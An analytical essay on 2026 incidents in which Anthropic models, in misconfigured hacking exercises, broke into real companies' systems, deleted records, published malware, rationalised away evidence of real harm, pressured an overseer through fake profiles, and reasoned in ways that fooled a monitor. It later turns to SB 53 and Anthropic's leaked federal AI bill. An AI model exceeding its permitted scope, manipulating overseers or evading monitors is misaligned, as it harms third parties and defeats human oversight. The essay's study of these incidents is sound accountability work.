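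All four break-ins began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. The instructions also didn't limit where Claude could look. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions, because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability.

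| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems in January after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target; took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
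| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly explained them away |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | Decided the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |

By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

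The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 had reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that test. An accidentally open connection therefore can't explain everything Mythos 5 did that summer.

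### Three possible explanations

All sides agree that the testers made an error, but they disagree about whether it fully explains Claude's behaviour. Claude may have sincerely believed that everything it reached was simulated, or it may have discounted evidence that some of it was real and continued with the task.

Suppose a security firm hires a man to break into an empty show house but gives him the wrong address. Inside he finds a half-eaten dinner and a child's drawings, tells himself that the firm staged them, and empties the safe. The wrong address explains why he was in a family's home, but not why he carried on after seeing the dinner. The family would have kept its money if either the firm had given him the right address or he had stopped to think, so the firm's mistake doesn't clear him.

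Anthropic had a reasonable argument that Claude was sincerely mistaken. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target is weak evidence that the target is real. But Claude should trust an assurance that it has no internet access less as contrary evidence accumulates. To use made-up numbers, suppose Claude starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation, then sees three independent signs that are each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:1,000, so Claude should be about 9% sure.

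Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dropped this objection, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never revisited that conclusion, even when outside machines began installing the package.

To test the model's sincerity, Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with altered evidence. If it was simply mistaken, stronger signs that the target was real should have stopped it. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In its September assessment,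 Anthropic called this "biased reasoning" and named a second problem, "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The explanation is different for Opus 4.7, which identified the company as real but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had given permission. The internal research model looks best because it stopped by itself, which Anthropic treated in July as a hopeful sign about its newer models. But the model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so the company now thinks it may have stopped by chance the first time.

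Anthropic also built a simulated version of the faulty exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three had the same faulty setup, so the difference comes from the models. The exact rates may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

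The explanation a company accepts affects what it does next. If the setup were the whole problem, closing the connection would be enough. Anthropic now thinks Claude should behave well even when the other protections fail, which requires better training. Better monitoring won't fully replace that training. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor too.

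### The letter to Congress and its correction

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The company relied heavily on the models' written reasoning.

On 10 August, 22 members of Congress, led by the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, challenged this judgement in a letter to Amodei containing 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour, and asked whether the company had any other evidence that Claude believed what it said.

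Anthropic told Congress in its reply on 24 August that the incidents were best seen as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin quotes this passage, and Mowshowitz reproduces the quotation.

Anthropic began to contradict this within a week. On 31 August, it attributed the incidents to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The 9 September assessment called the models' actions misaligned and withdrew the July judgement. Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, also reportedly said that the statement to Congress was a mistake and did not reflect the company's best understanding.

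Part of the letter's sentence can still be defended, because the September assessment found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task. But a model can behave in a misaligned way without having a misaligned goal. The claim that the misconfiguration was the best explanation could no longer be defended after the investigation, and most readers would have taken the sentence to mean that nothing was wrong with Claude.

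Anthropic also found that in these four cases the models never tried to conceal their actions, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents. This matters because a model that hid its actions would be much harder to catch. The finding doesn't cover the British test, which involved fake profiles. A less comfortable result was that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

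The timing is harder to defend than the wording. The letter mentioned follow-up experiments on what the models had believed, so Anthropic knew that the question needed more than transcripts. It could have told Congress that it wasn't yet sure. Casar (2026) complained in his response of 2 September that the company had said very little about the results of those experiments. To Anthropic's credit, the letter disclosed the most damaging fact, that Mythos 5 had correctly identified what a real attack would be and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

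Casar called the letter insufficient mainly because Anthropic had not told him how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment. For somebody with Calvin's worries about internal deployment, that omission may matter more than the disputed sentence. The post of 31 August gives a partial answer. Anthropic had checked recent internal tests of unreleased models and found that the models had used various setup errors, though without compromising anything outside the test environment. Those checks did not cover the whole year of internal use that Casar had asked about.

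### Comparison with OpenAI's disclosure

Anthropic published its first report six days after identifying the three incidents, though it could probably have kept quiet, since the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. It later released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR investigate, with wide access to its records and staff.

But Anthropic started looking only because of the example set by its rival OpenAI. The earliest of the first three incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, since April, and the fourth for about seven, since January.

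OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, two weeks before Anthropic's assessment. According to Casar, it also quarantined the model at the centre of its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic had paused outside security tests and some riskier training, and Casar asked whether it would also hold back comparable training runs until METR had finished its review. According to OpenAI's report, one of its teams had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody had passed on why it mattered. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) faults both companies for not releasing their logs.

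Meta and Google had similar incidents, which became public later. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real systems. Anthropic was therefore slower to disclose than OpenAI but quicker than the other two, and in its September assessment it was unusually frank about its own model's faults. Its disclosure was good by the standard of its industry, although the letter to Congress was the weakest part.

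### How many mistakes are too many

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter better, but he seems to think a company in its position should expect some errors. He is right that it would be a mistake to aim for none, because a company that waited to be certain before telling Congress anything would often answer too late to be useful.

The number of errors is a poor guide to whether there have been too many. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but many of the runs searched may never have had an open connection or a reason to use one. The rate could be far higher among runs with the same faults as those six, as the simulated exercise suggests. The acceptable rate also falls as models improve. If a break-in by the next model would do ten times as much damage, break-ins would have to become ten times rarer to keep the expected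 harm the same.

The direction of the errors is more informative. The July report and the letter both made Claude look safer than it was, whereas an honest slip could make a company look better or worse. The members of Congress had also explained the weakness in Anthropic's evidence two weeks before the company replied. But Anthropic's own researchers produced most of the evidence against the letter, and the company published it 16 days later, which a company determined to mislead Congress would be unlikely to do. Haste, or poor communication between the researchers and the people who wrote the letter, seems a more likely explanation.

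Amodei's argument is weaker for the break-ins themselves, because doing so much at once may have helped cause them. Anthropic trains its models partly by trial and error in simulated tasks, called environments. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems, including some that let a model cheat. In an experiment, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

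In August Anthropic suspected that the faults it had failed to remove had contributed to the summer's incidents. The September assessment found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not increase during the training runs it examined, so the suspicion remains unproven. If the suspicion is correct, the break-ins resulted partly from the pace that Calvin objects to in his first four entries, and the amount of work Anthropic does is no excuse for them.

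Anthropic has since told outside testers to verify before every test that their environments are sealed. It also wants them to tell models "You should not access the internet", not just that they have no access. Another break-in through an accidentally open connection would count heavily against the company, because it now knows how to prevent one. So would another reassuring statement to lawmakers that its own researchers contradict within weeks. METR's investigation is an outside check on the September assessment. If METR concluded that this assessment was also too lenient, Anthropic would have understated the problem three times.

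## California's SB 53 and Anthropic's leaked federal bill

Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, in 2025. About a year later it circulated a draft federal bill that would override much of that law, so the draft affects how much credit the company deserves for its support.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In spring 2026, Just Security counted California and New York as the only American jurisdictions with enforceable obligations on frontier developers. New York's law, the RAISE Act, doesn't take effect until January 2027.

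SB 53 covers companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which very few can afford. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
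- send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models;
- refrain from punishing employees who report serious dangers.

Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model escaping human control, or a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting largely on its own.

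California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much every 75 minutes at the $7 billion a year that Amodei reported in October 2025, and about every eight minutes by the third quarter of 2026. The company would probably worry more about a lawsuit from the state than about the fine.

SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release. A developer that publishes an honest but feeble framework, and follows it, has complied.

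### Whether supporting it was dangerous

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days before the legislature passed it, and was the first major AI developer to do so. The law requires little extra work from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and reports on its models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirror what the industry already does have become law and the most demanding ones have failed. SB 53 may even help Anthropic by making its rivals publish as much as it does, so any real sacrifice in endorsing it was political.

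Amodei's description of that time as "politically perilous" is well supported. In June 2025 Republicans in Congress were trying to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Amodei opposed the ban in a newspaper article, calling it "far too blunt an instrument".

On 14 October, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark. Amodei answered that Anthropic preferred a national standard, that Congress had been too slow, and that SB 53 exempted startups.

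*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how Republicans made a last-minute attempt in November to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws.

Still, AI regulation was unpopular mainly with the White House and much of the industry. The Senate had voted 99–1 in July to remove the ten-year ban, which many other AI companies also opposed. Six months after Trump's order, AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no sign that his administration had sued a state over an AI law. The administration did try to drive Anthropic out of federal work in 2026, but that dispute was about military use of Claude, though SB 53 may have added to the bad feeling. Amodei is right that the company took a risk. He also implies that it suffered for it, but nobody has shown that SB 53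 lost Anthropic a contract or a customer.

### Whether Anthropic wanted a stronger law

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in the law's strength. An earlier version would eventually have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic's endorsement asked for later improvements, including more detail about companies' safety tests. There is no public record of what Anthropic told legislators privately, so the claim that it pushed for a stronger bill before the vote depends largely on Amodei's word.

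Anthropic's behaviour since then supports him. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which adds an independent audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies. Anthropic endorsed it, but so did OpenAI (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*), and the bill passed almost unanimously, so by then supporting it took little courage. Massachusetts is a better test, because PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the company disagreed with other technology giants over a proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

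Anthropic's record from 2024 is less flattering. When California legislators were considering SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Newsom eventually vetoed, Anthropic asked them to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. He has since said that he had mixed feelings because fixed safety requirements can miss the biggest risks. That was a reasonable concern in 2024, but Anthropic still argued for weakening a strong bill that had a chance of becoming law. It argued for a stronger bill a year later, after legislators had settled on a modest one.

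### The power to block a model

By June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough. He explained that nobody in 2023 or 2024 knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have regulated the wrong things. Disclosure would let the public see the risks as they emerged, and legislators could then write precise rules. He believed Mythos Preview's hacking skills had proved that the risks were real.

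He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly made. He preferred regulation based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Companies would have to submit models above a certain level of training compute to a qualified third party, which would test them for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.

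The government could then block a model, or reverse its release, if it judged from that assessment that the risks were unacceptable. Amodei wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The testers could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises, inspects and holds to standards. He added that much stricter rules might be necessary "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material.

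Anthropic (2026) turned these ideas into a policy document, the Advanced AI Framework, which mentions licensing for evaluators. It also recommends that federal law preempt state law only within narrow federal functions, that doubtful cases go to the states, and that states keep their full authority if there is no strong federal law. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported on 10 June that the company wanted Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks.

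### The draft beside the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic then gave some congressional offices a draft bill based on the framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account. Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July.

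| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Independent evaluators that must meet standards and licensing requirements |
| How the government blocks a model | Commerce must persuade a federal judge that catastrophe is imminent | The government can stop the deployment of risky models, and critics consider its power much easier to use |
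| Which state laws fall | Those on frontier AI safety, such as SB 53, and apparently any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Largely the same safety laws, without the additional limit on suspending models |

Both bills leave child-safety laws alone. Anthropic's draft would also require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents. In those respects, it would replace much of SB 53 with a national version.

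#### Evaluators without a licence

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer may pay its evaluator, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

The condition on payment is weak protection. Even without a bonus for a favourable report, an evaluator has a reason to write one if it knows that an unfavourable report will lose it next year's contract. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own securities and could take their business elsewhere.

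A licence doesn't remove this incentive, but if the government can revoke it for leniency, an evaluator may lose more by being lenient than by losing a client. Anthropic's draft doesn't allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

This is also the clearest departure from the June proposals. Amodei wanted organisations that the government authorises and inspects, and the framework mentioned licensing. Another bill already contained such requirements and Anthropic could have copied them, so the difficulty of putting new ideas into legal language can't explain the omission.

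#### What the government must prove

To block a model, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Amodei's fourth risk, automated AI research, isn't a separate ground for blocking, although the draft deals with it elsewhere.

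Anthropic took the figures in the draft from California's SB 53, where they determine which risks a company must write about, so a high threshold mainly reduces paperwork. In the draft, they determine when the government may act. The draft also requires a risk to be "imminent", which is much harder to prove than the "foreseeable and material" risk required by SB 53.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can give a biology graduate a workable plan for a dangerous virus, but that making the virus would take a year in a laboratory. The danger is foreseeable, and the virus could kill far more than 50 people. A judge could still decide that the danger isn't imminent, and by the time it was, someone intending harm might already have the plan.

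Commerce must make its own detailed case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Courts usually give some weight to a specialist agency's technical judgement, but this judge would have to decide independently between the government's experts and the developer's.

The judge must also consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the judge has no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. In a made-up example, an order would certainly cost $1 billion in lost business, while the model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so blocking is worthwhile, but a judge who considered only the harm from the order would refuse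 it. A sensible judge would presumably consider both, since the danger is the reason for the case, but the one-sided instruction still favours the developer.

Under Anthropic's draft, a model can go on sale unless the government proves it is dangerous. Amodei's own comparison with aviation supports a different procedure. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, so the manufacturer has to show it is safe. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, the FAA grounded the type by emergency order in March 2019 without asking a judge first.

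#### Which state laws fall

When Congress preempts state law, it can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. Anthropic's draft sets a ceiling for state rules on public disclosure of risk, third-party evaluation and the reporting of critical incidents.

The Illinois audit requirement, for example, would remain law, but Illinois could no longer enforce it against a developer, even if the evaluator under the federal law had done a much poorer job. California's SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to remind children that they are talking to a machine, would remain enforceable because it protects children. Stanciuc reports that the draft also leaves civil-rights laws unchanged.

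Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, all of which the draft would override. Its head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger safety laws. The draft would have prevented them from passing such laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, which some comparisons with Anthropic's draft obscure. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft behind it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. Roll Call's *bipartisan ai draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group was running advertisements urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation. Anthropic's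 approach to preemption was therefore mostly ordinary for Washington, except for language apparently meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model. The draft would give Commerce a new way to seek one, but it would end the ways to do so through the states and bar other federal agencies from suspending a model. If Commerce's new power is very narrow, federal and state governments together could have less power to stop a dangerous model than they do now.

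### What critics liked

Hashim, whose article was among the harshest, acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in several ways, including good rules on how AI companies protect their systems and provisions for handling models that escape containment and risks from automated AI research. Both dangers are among those that worry safety advocates most. Calvin also said the draft contained good provisions.

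Mowshowitz described the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given the state laws it would override. That is a harsh verdict on a bill that would require outside evaluation nationwide, and it is plausible only if the states would otherwise have passed stronger laws soon. Hashim thought they would, because incidents with AI agents over the summer had made legislators much more willing to act.

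TechCrunch complained that the dangers covered by the draft were somewhat different from that summer's incidents, which mostly involved hacking by AI agents. That complaint is only partly fair, since cyberattacks and loss of control are two of the draft's three grounds for blocking. But none of the incidents had caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage, so Commerce would have had to argue that something far worse was about to happen.

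### Cimino's explanation and the replies

Anthropic first defended the leaked bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes a spokesperson as saying that it "represents the proposals" in the June framework and calling them "sensible policies". Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the bill translated those ideas into legislative language and that Anthropic would revise the part on preemption.

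Cimino defended preemption by saying that Anthropic had accepted it only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and wanted it to be narrow, "even scalpel-like". Congress had already overridden state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Some members were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation somewhere, so a bill might need preemption to pass. Anthropic would now make clear that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. With that change, an audit like Illinois's might survive.

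Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong federal standard. If he is right, it failed the condition Anthropic had set for overriding state law, and more precise wording on preemption wouldn't fix that unless Congress also strengthened the federal requirements.

On blocking, Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent dangers in workplaces, but also to guard against abuse. He agreed that the bar mustn't be so high that the government never uses its power. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He pointed out that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down immediately and argue about it afterwards.

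Their disagreement depends on which mistake is worse. If the government blocks a safe model, the developer loses some weeks of sales and its customers go without a useful product. If it fails to block a dangerous one, people may die, and a later ruling can't reverse that, which favours acting first. But an administration that can shut down a model overnight can also threaten to do so whenever a company displeases it.

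Anthropic had good reason to fear such threats in 2026. Export controls had shut down two of its best models after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls", and a federal judge had found that the government unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously, but notes that officials can already take a model down in practice, and that the way they did it damaged trust in American technology. A formal procedure with a quick appeal could protect Anthropic better than the current situation. For example, the law could let the government block a model for two weeks, after which it would have to convince a judge.

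Fear of political abuse explains why Anthropic wanted a court involved and other agencies kept out, but not why evaluators should certify themselves. An independent licensing board, or standards written into the law, could make evaluators more reliable without giving the White House a way to target particular companies. Anthropic's business interests are a more likely explanation for self-certification than its experience with the Trump administration, though careless drafting is also possible.

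Cimino was more accommodating about the thresholds, saying it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. This answer was the closest he came to what the critics wanted, but he didn't propose a lower figure.

### Amodei had not read it

In December Amodei said that he hadn't read the draft and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to. He probably meant the draft's override of state law, which Cimino had already promised to rewrite.

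If Amodei hadn't read the draft, his June essay is better evidence of what he personally wanted. But Calvin asked about Anthropic. Amodei had called for binding regulation of AI four months earlier, and his company then sent Congress a weaker version without his checking it. The draft dealt with the government's power to stop his own products, a subject on which he had published a long essay, so he had more reason to know its details than those of an ordinary lobbying document, which few people would expect the chief executive of a large company to know.

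His account is also hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October. If the team had exceeded its instructions, the company didn't have to tell Politico that Congress should act on these policies. Either nobody compared the draft with the framework before the company issued that statement, or the people who did saw no important difference, and both possibilities are worse for Anthropic than a drafting error.

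### What the draft does to the October defence

Anthropic's work on SB 53 still counts in its favour despite the leaked bill. The company supported that law when the White House was hostile to it, and the rest of the industry was slower to follow. In the leaked draft, Anthropic also proposed compulsory evaluations and new security rules for itself, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only to be free of state laws.

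The bill does more to undermine the fourth entry on Amodei's list, the June essay. He counted the essay as costly because it called for strong regulation of Anthropic's business. But it has no legal force, so the company would bear that cost only if Congress passed a law like the one the essay described. Anthropic's bill left out the licensing of evaluators and made it very difficult to block a model, though licensing and blocking were the provisions that would have constrained the company most.

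In November Amodei asked for more, setting out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. Speed limits would keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the frontier as a whole would advance at a controlled pace. The speed limits would restrict Anthropic much more than anything in its leaked draft. He calls the principles an early outline, like the June proposals that his team later turned into a bill. It will be easier to judge whether Anthropic is willing to accept the restrictions once it gives Congress the legal text, particularly the parts about who may inspect its models and who may stop them.
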